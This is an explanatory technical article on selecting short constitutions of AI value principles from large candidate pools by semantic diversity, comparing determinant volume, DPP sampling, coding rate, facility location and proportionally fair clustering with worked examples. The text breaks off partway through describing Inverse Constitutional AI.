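# Selecting value principles by semantic diversity in embedding space

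## The selection problem and the argument for diversity

In artificial intelligence, a constitution is a short list of principles that developers use to train, steer or judge a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A principle is a sentence in ordinary language about how the system should behave or how to judge its answers, such as "be honest" or "choose the response that is least harmful". Developers usually start with a candidate pool, a large and repetitive collection of principles, which they have to cut down. One way to do this is volume selection. A computer turns each sentence in the pool into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a direction in a space of many dimensions, and keeps the set of sentences whose vectors span the greatest volume. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction add little volume, so the method favours lists with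 little repetition. It is less certain that such a list also covers what people care about.

The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it. A judge model then compares pairs of answers under a principle, and further training moves the first model towards the answers that the judge picked. Anthropic has since replaced the plain list of principles for its own model, Claude, with a long constitution that explains its reasons, as Nolan reported in January 2026 in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to cope with new situations, though the company keeps a few fixed rules for the most dangerous requests. Short lists remain common elsewhere. Researchers use them as rubrics,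 or criteria for scoring an answer, and as rules for training reward models, which score answers during training.

### Where the candidates come from

Some pools come from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement, which left 275. The researchers then selected the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution at the time.

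Other pools come from preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person liked better. The records contain no reasons, so a language model has to guess at principles that would explain each choice. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) generated 400 candidates per dataset this way, sorted them into 100 groups and chose 30.

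Language models can also write principles directly, in whatever number researchers want. For *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, models wrote 12,920 criteria for 1,000 user questions. The researchers discarded 4,512 of them, mostly because they failed to separate good answers from bad or gave unstable verdicts. For *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules from a handful of source documents. The researchers then selected a diverse set of 100 with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours sets of dissimilar items.

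### Why the list has to be short

Judging by separate principles takes one judgement per principle per case. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, which required 333,000 judgements. They had already cut the list to 185 from 495 items gathered from earlier constitutions, public submissions and psychology. Finding out what a principle does to a trained model takes even more work, because each version of the constitution needs its own training run.

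Cost is a good reason to shorten a list of principles, but a weaker one each year as prices fall. In *Autorubric* (2026), 5,586 judgements on long research answers cost $130.06, or about 2.3 cents each. At that price, testing 1,000 principles on 10,000 cases, which takes ten million judgements, would cost about $230,000, and testing 30 principles would cost about $7,000. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a new kind of judge that returns only probabilities over the permitted answers and takes all the criteria for a text in one request. It made about 5,000 judgements for six cents, and in most comparisons it was not significantly less accurate than ordinary language models. At that rate, the ten million judgements would cost about $130, though the comparison is rough because the texts were shorter.

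Repetition is the more durable reason to select for diversity. If each principle on a list gets one vote, an idea that appears four times gets four votes, even though nobody decided to give it more weight. The same happens in training when the procedure draws a principle at random for each comparison. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare the mistake to that of a doctor who treats two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence. They also found that GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone. We can't attribute the whole drop to overlap, since such criteria may also be vague or favor the worse answer.

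When Clifford and colleagues predicted people's choices by majority vote among principles, using more than 20 or 30 principles also added little accuracy. On one dataset the predictions got worse, because weak principles began to outvote good ones. Selecting principles by their individual scores produced near-duplicates, such as one about "concrete examples or specific details" and another about "specific, concrete examples", each with its own exceptions. On new data these repetitive lists predicted choices about as well as more varied ones, but the repetition made them worse accounts of what people wanted.

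Researchers disagree about whether to remove near-duplicates. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria in five roles, including user, educator and domain expert, and deleted only exact duplicates. They reason that if several roles independently produce nearly the same criterion, the agreement may be a sign that it matters. Huang and colleagues instead merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it.

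### Turning principles into vectors

Nobody can compare thousands of sentences pair by pair, so researchers hand the comparison to an embedding model. This is a language model that reads a text and returns a vector, the text's embedding. The model has learned to give texts of similar meaning similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

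cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so a higher cosine means a shorter distance.

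Three principles will serve as a running example:

- H: "be honest"
- T: "tell the truth"
- P: "protect personal data"

Suppose the cosine between H and T is 0.9, and the cosine between P and each of them is 0.2. These values are assumed for easy arithmetic and don't come from a model. H and T are then about 26 degrees apart, at a distance of 0.45, while P is about 78 degrees from each of them, at a distance of 1.26. If there is room for only two principles, volume selection uses a determinant to find the pair that spans the largest area. H and T span a small area, while P and either of the others span nearly the maximum for two vectors of length 1. Volume selection therefore keeps P and either H or T, since those two pairs span equal areas.

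That answer seems right. Most people reducing the three sentences to two would make the same choice, and much of the method's appeal comes from cases like this one.

### The argument

To get from the small case to a pool of thousands takes an argument with three premises:

1. The pool contains what people care about.
2. Distance between embedded sentences tracks difference in value content, meaning what a principle asks for as distinct from the words in which it asks.
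3. The set of greatest volume covers the pool best.

Therefore the chosen set covers what people care about.

All three have to be true, because selection can't add a concern that is missing from the pool, and even a perfect selection rule doesn't help if the embedding puts the principles in the wrong places.

The premise about the pool is plausible because the pool is large and open. When a thousand participants can all add their own statements, a common worry is unlikely to go unmentioned. A concern that people raise when asked openly, but that no sentence in the pool expresses, would count against the premise. Preference data are an obvious place to look for such concerns, because people comment on the answers in front of them and have little reason to mention something the model already does well. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared one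 set of written reasons for preferences with survey answers about how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the survey answers.

Surveys also have gaps. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends and family. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of those survey answers, has participants born in 75 countries but over-represents Britain and the United States. For pools written by a model, Fu and colleagues found that asking in five roles worked better than asking the same generic evaluator five times. With a small model, the criteria from five roles picked out the best answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the criteria from the repeated evaluator.

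The premise about distance is attractive partly for practical reasons. An embedding model needs no human labels, can handle a pool too large for any committee to read, and tends to put paraphrases close together. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a language model checks new criteria for redundancy. Its prompt tells it to "match on meaning, not wording" and gives "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as an example of overlap. The two phrases share no words, but an embedding model would need to place them close together. Two kinds of failure would count against the premise. Principles with opposite demands might lie close together, as could happen with P and a sentence that tells the system to publish personal data, and volume selection might then discard one side of a real disagreement. Or two very different wordings of one demand might lie far apart and take up two places on the list.

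It is also not entirely clear what counts as a difference in value content. Under the *CriterAlign* instructions, a criterion that merely narrows an existing one is redundant. "Protect children's personal data" would then be dropped if the broader principle P were already on the list, although some parents might consider it the most important rule.

The argument for selecting by volume is that a short list has few places and a near-duplicate wastes one. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* also links diversity to coverage, stating that choosing more diverse rules ensures a selection that is "representative and distinct". Diverse rules are distinct, but they may not be representative, because a sentence can be far from all the others either because it expresses a neglected value or because it is odd. One of the principles in Clifford and colleagues' lists favours the response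 with "more specific hashtags", and in a general pool it would probably have few close neighbours and so add a good deal of volume. Volume selection also ignores how many people asked for each principle. If three hundred people asked for honesty and one for hashtags, the two directions would count equally. The premise that diversity gives coverage would be doubtful if high-volume lists regularly left large parts of the pool with nothing similar on the list, or if some other selection rule regularly left less of the pool uncovered.

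### What a list can cover

Even with all three premises granted, "covers" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It may refer to ideas, to cases or to people.

A list covers ideas to the extent that each distinct demand in the pool is represented on it. Huang and colleagues were counting this kind of coverage when they arrived at 95. Coverage of cases measures how often the principles apply. Clifford and colleagues define the coverage of a principle as the share of comparisons to which it applies, whichever answer it favours, and the natural extension to a list is the share to which at least one of its principles applies. In one of their runs, half of the 30 chosen principles each applied to no more than about 0.4% of the training comparisons.

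A list of principles can cover people in the sense that every group accepts what is on it, or in the sense that every group finds its own main concern there. Huang and colleagues measured acceptance by sorting participants into opinion groups based on their votes and estimating the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement. They multiplied these probabilities to get the statement's score, so a statement that one group rejects scores low even if it is popular with the others.

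Volume selection aims to cover different ideas, and it relies on the premise about distance to do so. It does not consider how many cases a principle applies to or how many people support it. In the running example, suppose that 80 of 100 conversations contain a claim of fact and that five of those 80 also involve personal data. H and P together cover two ideas, and H and T only one, but both pairs apply to the same 80 conversations. Suppose also that there are two groups of people. In the first, 95% agree with H and 95% with P, while in the second, 90% agree with H but only 60% with P. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives about 0.86 for H and 0.57 for P. The cut-off in Huang and colleagues' experiment was 0.723, which would remove P even though most people in both groups support it. Volume selection would keep P regardless of how many people supported it.

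## Volume, determinants and coding rate

Volume selection scores each possible list of principles with a determinant, a single number computed from the cosines between the principles on the list.

### Squared volume

To find the score of a list, scale the embedding of each principle to length 1 and write the cosine between every pair in a square table, or matrix. The diagonal contains only ones, because every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. For two principles with cosine c, the determinant multiplies the two entries on the diagonal and subtracts the product of the other two:

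det L = 1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos² θ = sin² θ, which is the square of the area of the parallelogram they form. In the running example, "be honest" (H) and "tell the truth" (T) have a cosine of 0.9 and score 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. "Protect personal data" (P) has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them, so either pair with P scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The formula squares the cosine, so a cosine of −0.9 gives the same score as 0.9, which matters when principles oppose each other.

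Three vectors form the edges of a slanted box. If the three cosines are a, b and c, the squared volume of the box is 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c². For H, T and P this comes to

1 + 2(0.9)(0.2)(0.2) − 0.81 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.182

The same rule holds for lists of any length. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes the determinant as "the squared volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the vectors", where a parallelepiped is a slanted box in any number of dimensions.

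The volume of a box is the area of its base times its height, and this explains what happens when a list grows. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, use the rule in this form:

new determinant = old determinant × d²

Here d is the height of the new vector above the span of the old ones. The span is the set of all vectors made by scaling the old vectors and adding them together. Adding P to H and T multiplies 0.19 by 0.958, and adding T to H and P multiplies 0.96 by 0.190. Both products are 0.182, but P is almost as far from the span of the other two as a vector can be, while T is close to the span of H and P.

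The determinant also detects repetition that no single pair shows. Suppose that P and "keep children safe" are at right angles, and that "protect children's personal data" lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. No pair scores below 0.5, but all three together score 0 because they lie in one plane and a flat box has no volume. Chen and colleagues, who were recommending films and songs, count this as an advantage over methods that compare items only two at a time. It is less clearly an advantage for principles, because these three get the same score as a list that repeats a sentence, even though a parent might think the one about personal data adds a good deal to the other two.

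Determinants of long lists are tiny. For a list of thirty principles, the determinant is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ if every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product of squared heights into a sum and ranks lists in the same order.

### Drawing a list at random

A determinantal point process, or DPP, turns these scores into probabilities. Physicists introduced DPPs to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that statistically repel one another. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes later uses, such as picking varied search results and building summaries from dissimilar sentences.

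Let L be the matrix of cosines for the whole pool, and let L_S be the part of it that belongs to a set S. The DPP gives S the probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_S) over every possible set, so the probabilities add up to 1. That sum includes the empty set, which has a determinant of 1 by convention. For the three principles the denominator is 6.292.

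| List | Squared volume | Chance if any size is allowed | Chance if the size is two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 15.9% | – |
| H alone, T alone or P alone | 1 each | 15.9% each | – |
| H and T | 0.19 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| H and P | 0.96 | 15.3% | 45.5% |
| T and P | 0.96 | 15.3% | 45.5% |
| H, T and P | 0.182 | 2.9% | – |

A developer who wants two principles has little use for a procedure that returns none about one time in six. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, solved this by fixing the size at k and dividing by the sum over sets of that size only:

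P(S) = det(L_S) / (sum of det(L_R) over all sets R of size k)

For k = 2 the sum is 0.19 + 0.96 + 0.96 = 2.11, which gives the redundant pair a 9% chance and each of the others 45.5%. A choice that ignored similarity would give each pair a one-third chance. Fixing the size also avoids a problem with ordinary DPPs, in which the same matrix determines both how many items are chosen and which ones. Kulesza and Taskar argue that fitting the matrix to the number of items can distort which ones it favors.

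For a realistic pool, the sum has too many terms to add one by one, since there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 principles from 1,000. Kulesza and Taskar instead calculate it exactly from the eigenvalues of L, which describe how far the vectors spread in different directions. They can then draw a list with exactly the right probability in a reasonable time.

In a repetitive pool, a random draw from a DPP can differ a lot from the list with the greatest volume. Suppose the pool contains 50 wordings of the demand for honesty, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two, and one sentence about personal data, with a cosine of 0.2 to each. A DPP fixed at two sentences draws each pair with probability proportional to its determinant. The 1,225 pairs of honesty sentences have a determinant of 0.19 each, or 232.75 in total, while the 50 pairs that include personal data have a determinant of 0.96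 each, or 48 in total. The DPP therefore leaves out personal data about 83% of the time. An ordinary random choice would leave it out 96% of the time, and maximising the volume would always include it.

A random draw gives some weight to how often an idea appears in the pool, and the maximum gives none. Which is better depends on whether repetition is a sign of importance.

Researchers have both sampled sets from a DPP and searched for the most probable one. In *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled sets of rules because finding the best set exactly was too hard, though they compared the rules by the scores they produced, not by their wording. When Kulesza and Taskar used DPPs to write summaries, they got better results by searching for the most probable set. Random sampling can also give two developers different constitutions from the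 same pool, which may be hard to explain to the people who contributed to the pool.

### Adding quality to similarity

So far every principle has counted equally. A DPP can also take account of how good each one is, by splitting each entry of L into three factors:

L_ij = q_i q_j s_ij

The number s_ij is the cosine between principles i and j, and q_i is the quality of principle i, any positive number. This amounts to stretching the vector of principle i from length 1 to length q_i. The score of a set then separates into two parts:

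det(L_S) = (product of q_i² over the set) × det(s_S)

The first part is larger when the principles are good, and the second is larger when they are dissimilar. Pure volume selection is the special case in which every q_i is 1.

In the running example, suppose H and T both have quality q, and P has quality 1. H and T together score 0.19q⁴, while H and P score 0.96q². The redundant pair scores higher only if q² is greater than 0.96/0.19, or about 5.05, so both honesty sentences are selected only if each has more than about 2.25 times the quality of P.

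Quality could come from public support. In the earlier example, two imagined groups gave H a joint approval score of about 0.86 and P a score of 0.57. If these scores serve as quality and T has the same support as H, then H and T together score about 0.10, and H and P about 0.23. P therefore stays on the list, although the cut-off in that example would have removed it. The method can take account of what people think, but someone has to supply the approval scores and decide how much they count. That decision matters because quality is squared, so doubling a principle's quality multiplies the score of every list that contains it by four.

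Chen and colleagues make the trade-off adjustable. Their score is

θ × (sum of the items' relevance) + (1 − θ) × log det(s_S)

with θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 only dissimilarity counts, and at θ = 1 only relevance does. Kulesza and Taskar instead learned the quality of sentences from examples of good summaries. Neither method tells a developer what makes a principle good, and there is no obvious set of model constitutions to learn from.

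### Searching for the largest volume

For three principles, one can compare every pair. For larger pools, finding the list of greatest volume is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the pool grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even a rough approximation is hard in the worst case. Civril (2009), in *Column Subset Selection for Approximating Matrices*, proved that for some constant c it is NP-hard to guarantee a volume within a factor of 2^(−ck) of the best, where k is the number of vectors chosen. Since a volume is a product of k heights, this shortfall is like losing a fixed share of the height at every principle.

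Most researchers use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice available at each step and never goes back. In the version by Chen and colleagues it works like this:

1. Give each principle a squared height d² equal to its squared length, which is 1 if the vectors have length 1.
2. Put the principle with the largest d² on the list.
3. Reduce the d² of every remaining principle to its squared height above the span of the list.
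4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is long enough.

In the running example, all three principles start with a squared height d² of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. Suppose it is H. Then d² falls to 0.19 for T and 0.96 for P, so P comes second. After that, d² for T falls only to 0.1896, because P shares very little with T beyond what H already accounts for.

The arbitrary start can lead the algorithm to a worse selection. In the earlier example of three sentences about children and personal data, "protect children's personal data" is at 45 degrees to each of the other two. If the algorithm starts with that sentence, the final pair scores 0.5, while the best pair, made up of the other two sentences, scores 1. A developer can reduce the risk by running the algorithm from several starting points, or by trying swaps at the end and keeping any that increase the volume.

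Civril also proved that greedy selection always achieves a volume at least 2^(−O(k log k)) times the largest possible, where O(k log k) means a quantity that grows no faster than a constant times k log k. The factor 1/k! is of this form, and for k = 30 it is about 4 × 10⁻³³, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a list of that length. He also constructed a case in which the loss grows exponentially with k, but such cases seem to be uncommon. *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (Hemmi, Oki and colleagues, 2022) says that the greedy algorithm "often finds high-quality solutions", and Chen and colleagues describe its theoretical guarantees as relatively weak but its results as promising.

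Speed is not much of a problem for lists of principles, though it matters more to a company that has to choose films for millions of users. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues takes steps proportional to k² times the size of the pool, or about a million to choose 30 principles from 1,000. They reported that it ran about 100 times faster than an earlier exact version. Han, Kambadur and colleagues (2017), in *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes*, had gained speed by approximating the determinants, which according to Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy by about 0.2%.

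Replacing any principle on the list of greatest volume with a sentence still in the pool can't increase the volume. The new sentence is therefore no further from the span of the remaining principles than the one it replaced. This means that no omitted sentence is further from the span of the whole list than each listed principle is from the span of the others.

Greedy selection gives a similar assurance without extra computation. The algorithm always takes the principle with the greatest height above the current span, so no principle left in the pool can be higher above the span than the last one was when it was chosen. If the last d² was 0.3, at least 70% of the squared length of every omitted vector lies within the span of the list.

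This argument does support the premise that volume gives coverage, but being in the span of a list is a weak kind of coverage. "Protect children's personal data" lies in the span of "protect personal data" and "keep children safe", though it is 45 degrees from both. A vector can also lie in the span of thirty others as a complicated mixture of them, some with negative weights, that no reader would recognise as a principle on the list.

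### When greedy selection has a guarantee

There is a much better-known guarantee for greedy algorithms, but it applies only to scores of a certain type. A score f is submodular if an item adds less the more the set already contains. Formally, whenever A is part of a larger set B, and x is in neither,

f(A with x) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x) − f(B)

The logarithm of the determinant has this property because adding x changes it by log d², and d, the height of x, cannot rise as the list grows and its span gets larger. For T, using natural logarithms, the change is 0 if the list is empty, −1.661 if it contains H and −1.663 if it contains H and P. Some fast versions of the algorithm rely on this property. If a principle's old score is already below the best new one, they don't recalculate it, since it cannot have risen. Hemmi and colleagues combined this shortcut, called lazy evaluation, with the method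 of Chen and colleagues.

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k items. The guarantee holds if the score is submodular, monotone (adding an item never lowers it) and 0 for the empty set.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set of k items scores M and the greedy list scores less than that by some gap. Adding the whole best set to the greedy list would bring its score to at least M, because adding items never lowers the score. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those k items alone sum to at least the gap, so at least one item gains at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap, which is less than 1/e of it. For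 k = 30, the greedy list scores at least 63.8% of M.

The plain log-determinant of unit vectors fails the monotonicity condition. Adding a principle adds log d² to the score, and a vector of length 1 has a height d of at most 1, so the addition never raises the score and nearly always lowers it. The scores are also negative, which makes "63% of the best score" meaningless. Kulesza and Taskar note that their problem is not monotone in general, but that the greedy algorithm seems to work well anyway.

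For the same reason, a developer can't use volume to decide how long the list should be. If the algorithm stopped when the score no longer rose, it would stop after one principle. The developer has to choose the length on some other basis, such as the budget for judgements.

Replacing log det(L_S) with log det(I + L_S) restores the guarantee. The change can be pictured as giving each principle an extra dimension of its own, at right angles to everything else, and a length of 1 in it. The height d is then always at least 1, so log d² is never negative. The empty set scores 0, and the score is still submodular for the same reason as before. In the running example, det(I + L_S) is 2 for any single principle, 3.19 for H and T, 3.96 for either pair that includes P, and 6.292 for all three.

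The drawback of this change is that the extra dimensions make every principle look partly new. The pair H and P used to score about five times as much as H and T, and now it scores only 1.24 times as much. Two identical sentences used to score 0 and now score 3. The two measures can also rank lists differently. Suppose one list has two identical sentences and a third at right angles to them, and another has three sentences that have a cosine of 0.8 with one another. The plain determinant is 0 for the first list and 0.104 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. The modified version gives 6 and 5.184, so it ranks the first higher. Many people would also rank the first higher, since it contains two clearly different ideas and the second contains three similar ones.

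A developer also can't show that a list is free of repetition by citing the theorem alone, because a repetitive list can score above the guaranteed 63.8% of the maximum. Thirty perpendicular principles have the maximum score of 30 log 2. A list of ten perpendicular principles, each repeated three times, scores 10 log 4, or 20 log 2, which is two thirds of the maximum. Greedy selection would not choose that list if thirty perpendicular principles were available, because a repeat adds less to the score than a new direction does.

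### Coding rate

The coding rate is a close relative of log det(I + L_S) that comes from data compression. Suppose someone wants to store a set of vectors in a computer and can accept a small error ε in each. If the vectors are bunched together, a few bits per vector are enough, but if they point in many directions, it takes more. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, used an estimate of the average number of bits to train networks that sort images, so that images of different kinds would spread out and images of one kind would stay close together. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, later used a version of it to shorten a list of criteria for judging AI answers. For n embeddings placed side by side as the columns of a matrix E, their version is

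coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

EᵀE is the matrix of dot products between the embeddings, which are cosines when the vectors have length 1. If the logarithm is to base 2, the result is in bits. The original formula of Yu and colleagues also multiplies EᵀE by the number of embedding dimensions. Leaving that factor out has the same effect as choosing a larger ε, so values of ε from the two papers are not comparable.

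When ε is very small, the identity matrix has little effect, and the coding rate ranks lists of a given length much as the plain determinant does. When ε is larger, small differences between sentences fall within the permitted error. With ε² = 0.5 and two principles, ε²n is exactly 1, so the coding rate is half of log det(I + L_S). This gives 0.84 bits for H and T and 0.99 bits for H and P.

Dividing by n breaks the conditions for the guarantee again. Each new principle reduces the weight of all the others, so the score can fall. With the same ε, adding T to H and P raises the rate from 0.993 to 0.999 bits, but adding an exact copy of H instead lowers it to 0.973. The score also isn't submodular. If H and P are at right angles, their rate is exactly 1 bit, and adding copies of H one at a time lowers it by 0.020 bits, then 0.026, then 0.021. In a submodular score, the third loss would be at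 least as large as the second.

Xie and colleagues consider the falling score an advantage because it gives the algorithm a stopping point, which the plain determinant lacks. They add criteria greedily until the gain drops below a threshold. Where the algorithm stops, however, depends on ε. In the example, a third sentence that has a cosine of 0.2 with P lowers the rate if its cosine with H is above about 0.92 when ε² = 0.5, or above about 0.97 when ε² = 0.1. The formula gives no basis for choosing ε, and a developer who sets it is deciding how similar two principles must be before the second counts as a repeat.

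A developer who has fixed the length of the list at k principles can restore the guarantee by dividing by k at every step, regardless of how many principles have been chosen so far. The score is then monotone and submodular, and it equals the coding rate once the list is complete. The algorithm would no longer stop by itself, but it can be stopped when the list reaches k principles.

Xie and colleagues say that a high coding rate promotes coverage, meaning that the chosen criteria span new directions. However, the coding rate and the determinant both depend only on the sentences on the list. If a developer added a thousand sentences about medical advice to the pool and selected none of them, neither score would change. Other scores, such as facility location, also depend on the sentences left out. Facility location measures how close each sentence in the pool is to its nearest neighbour on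 the list.

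## Spread, coverage and fair representation

Volume selection assumes that if the chosen principles are far from one another, every principle left off the list will be close to at least one of them. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly presents DPPs and two other methods as ways to cover a space of examples. But the methods measure coverage differently and can choose very different lists from the same pool.

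### Rival definitions

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing shops or warehouses close to customers. Each sentence i in the pool V earns credit for its similarity to the nearest sentence on the list S, and the score is the total:

F(S) = sum over all i in V of (largest s_ij among all j in S)

As before, s_ij is a cosine. If no cosine is negative, this score meets all the conditions for greedy selection's 63% guarantee.

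The k-centre method chooses k sentences to minimise the largest distance from any sentence in the pool to its nearest chosen sentence, so a selection's score depends only on the worst-served sentence. A greedy version, farthest-point selection, repeatedly adds the sentence farthest from all those already chosen.

K-means divides the pool into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to keep the total squared distance between embeddings and their centres small. Each centre is a mean of embeddings rather than a sentence, so the developer still has to pick a principle from each cluster.

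*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) treats each point as a person who wants a representative nearby. With n people and k representatives, any group of at least n/k people is entitled to one. A list of representatives fails if such a group can name a candidate that is closer to every member than anything on the list. For a list of 30 principles and 1,002 people, the group needs at least 34 members.

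### Three opinions and two places

Suppose 100 people each submit one principle and the list has room for two. Sixty people submit A, "give accurate answers", and 39 submit B, "admit when you are unsure". One person submits C, about something unrelated. The embeddings, again assumed for easy arithmetic, are:

- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1)

A and B have a cosine of 0.6, and C is at right angles to both.

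| Pair | Squared volume | Facility location | Largest distance to the list | Proportionally fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.64 | 99 | 1.41 | Yes |
| A and C | 1 | 84.4 | 0.89 | Yes |
| B and C | 1 | 76 | 0.89 | No |

Volume selection always gives one of the two places to C, which only one person submitted. It also doesn't distinguish between A and B, although 21 more people submitted A. Facility location picks A and B. It gives A and C a score of 84.4, which is the sum of 60 for the people who submitted A, 39 × 0.6 = 23.4 for those who submitted B, and 1 for the person who submitted C.

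The k-centre method picks the same sentences as volume selection here, because without C one sentence would have nothing similar on the list. Choosing the greatest volume therefore gives good coverage in one sense, since it tends not to leave any idea far from everything on the list. It does worse at covering people, most of whom may care more about the second most common view than about C.

The fairness test rules out only the pair B and C, because all 60 supporters of A would be better off with A. It accepts the pair A and C because B has only 39 supporters, and a group needs 50 to claim a place on a list of two. On a list of three, a group would need only 34.

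K-means puts B and C in one cluster and A in the other, for a total squared distance of 1.95. The total would be 1.97 if C joined A instead, and 18.9 if A joined B. A random pick from the cluster of B and C gives B 39 times out of 40, and picking the sentence nearest the centre always gives B.

These results depend on the pool containing all 100 submissions. If the developer first merges duplicates, only three sentences remain, and facility location scores the pairs 2, 2.6 and 2.6, the same ranking that volume selection gives. Facility location measures how well a pair covers people only if the pool still records how many of them submitted each idea. After merging, it counts each idea once, however many people submitted it.

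A random draw from a DPP takes some account of repetition, as in the earlier example of 50 honesty sentences. In the full pool, it selects C only about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a choice that ignores similarity. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) similarly reports that, when sampling data, outliers (points unlike the rest) harmed DPP sampling less than the other methods tested. The objection to volume selection therefore applies mostly to maximising the volume.

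### What groups are entitled to

Proportional fairness is attractive for writing a constitution because nobody has to decide in advance which groups to protect, and one odd sentence isn't entitled to a place. It is a different goal from diversity, since very different principles could all come from people of one age and country. *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (2016) separates the volume spanned by items' features from the spread of items across sensitive attributes, and treats only the second as fairness.

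Fairness can also conflict with the usual measures of good clustering. In an example from Chen, Fain and colleagues, a city must place three parks for a sprawling suburb and two dense districts, each with a third of the population. The districts are close together and the suburb is far away. Minimising total distance gives the suburb two parks and makes the districts share one, because people in the suburb have further to travel. A fair solution gives each area its own park. With principles, the suburb would be one value that people express in many scattered ways, and the districts would be two distinct values expressed in similar words.

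A perfectly fair list doesn't always exist. In the worst case, every list leaves an entitled group whose members could all halve their distance to a representative. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* gives an algorithm which guarantees that no entitled group could reduce all its members' distances by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4. The algorithm grows a ball around every candidate at the same speed and selects a candidate once its ball contains n/k people who aren't already assigned to a selected candidate.

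*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) objects that the definition can underrepresent large groups. A group of 10,000 people in one place may be large enough for ten representatives, but the definition allows them only one, because none of them would gain from a second in the same place. This seems less of a problem for a constitution than for parks, since a constitution doesn't need ten copies of "be honest". It does matter if each principle gets one vote, because the view of 10,000 people then counts no more than that of a much smaller group.

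Research on public deliberation has tried to deal with this. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) defines balanced justified representation, which matches each person to one statement on the list so that each statement represents about n/k people. The list fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their own match below it. In the example, A and C would each have to represent 50 people. The best arrangement matches 50 supporters of A to A, and leaves C to represent its author, the other ten supporters of A and all 39 supporters of B. The 49 supporters of A and B matched to C would all be better off with A, and the list passes only because they are one short of 50.

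A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), explains why the balance matters. If most people hold one opinion and a minority hold the opposite, a list with one statement for each can satisfy a weaker rule without a balance condition, even though giving them equal space misleads readers about how common each opinion is. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) applies the related idea of justified representation to citizens' assemblies, to audit how well a few questions for an expert panel represent everyone who proposed one.

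Rules of this kind require data on how much each person values each statement. Proportionally fair clustering of embeddings uses distance instead, which again assumes that distance tracks value content. It also treats each sentence as a person. Bell and colleagues applied the method to survey answers, where this is reasonable, but they advise against using it for principles inferred from preference data, because the annotators didn't choose the prompts they saw.

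### One principle per cluster

For preference data, several researchers have used ordinary clustering instead. In Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers, and at which one the person preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
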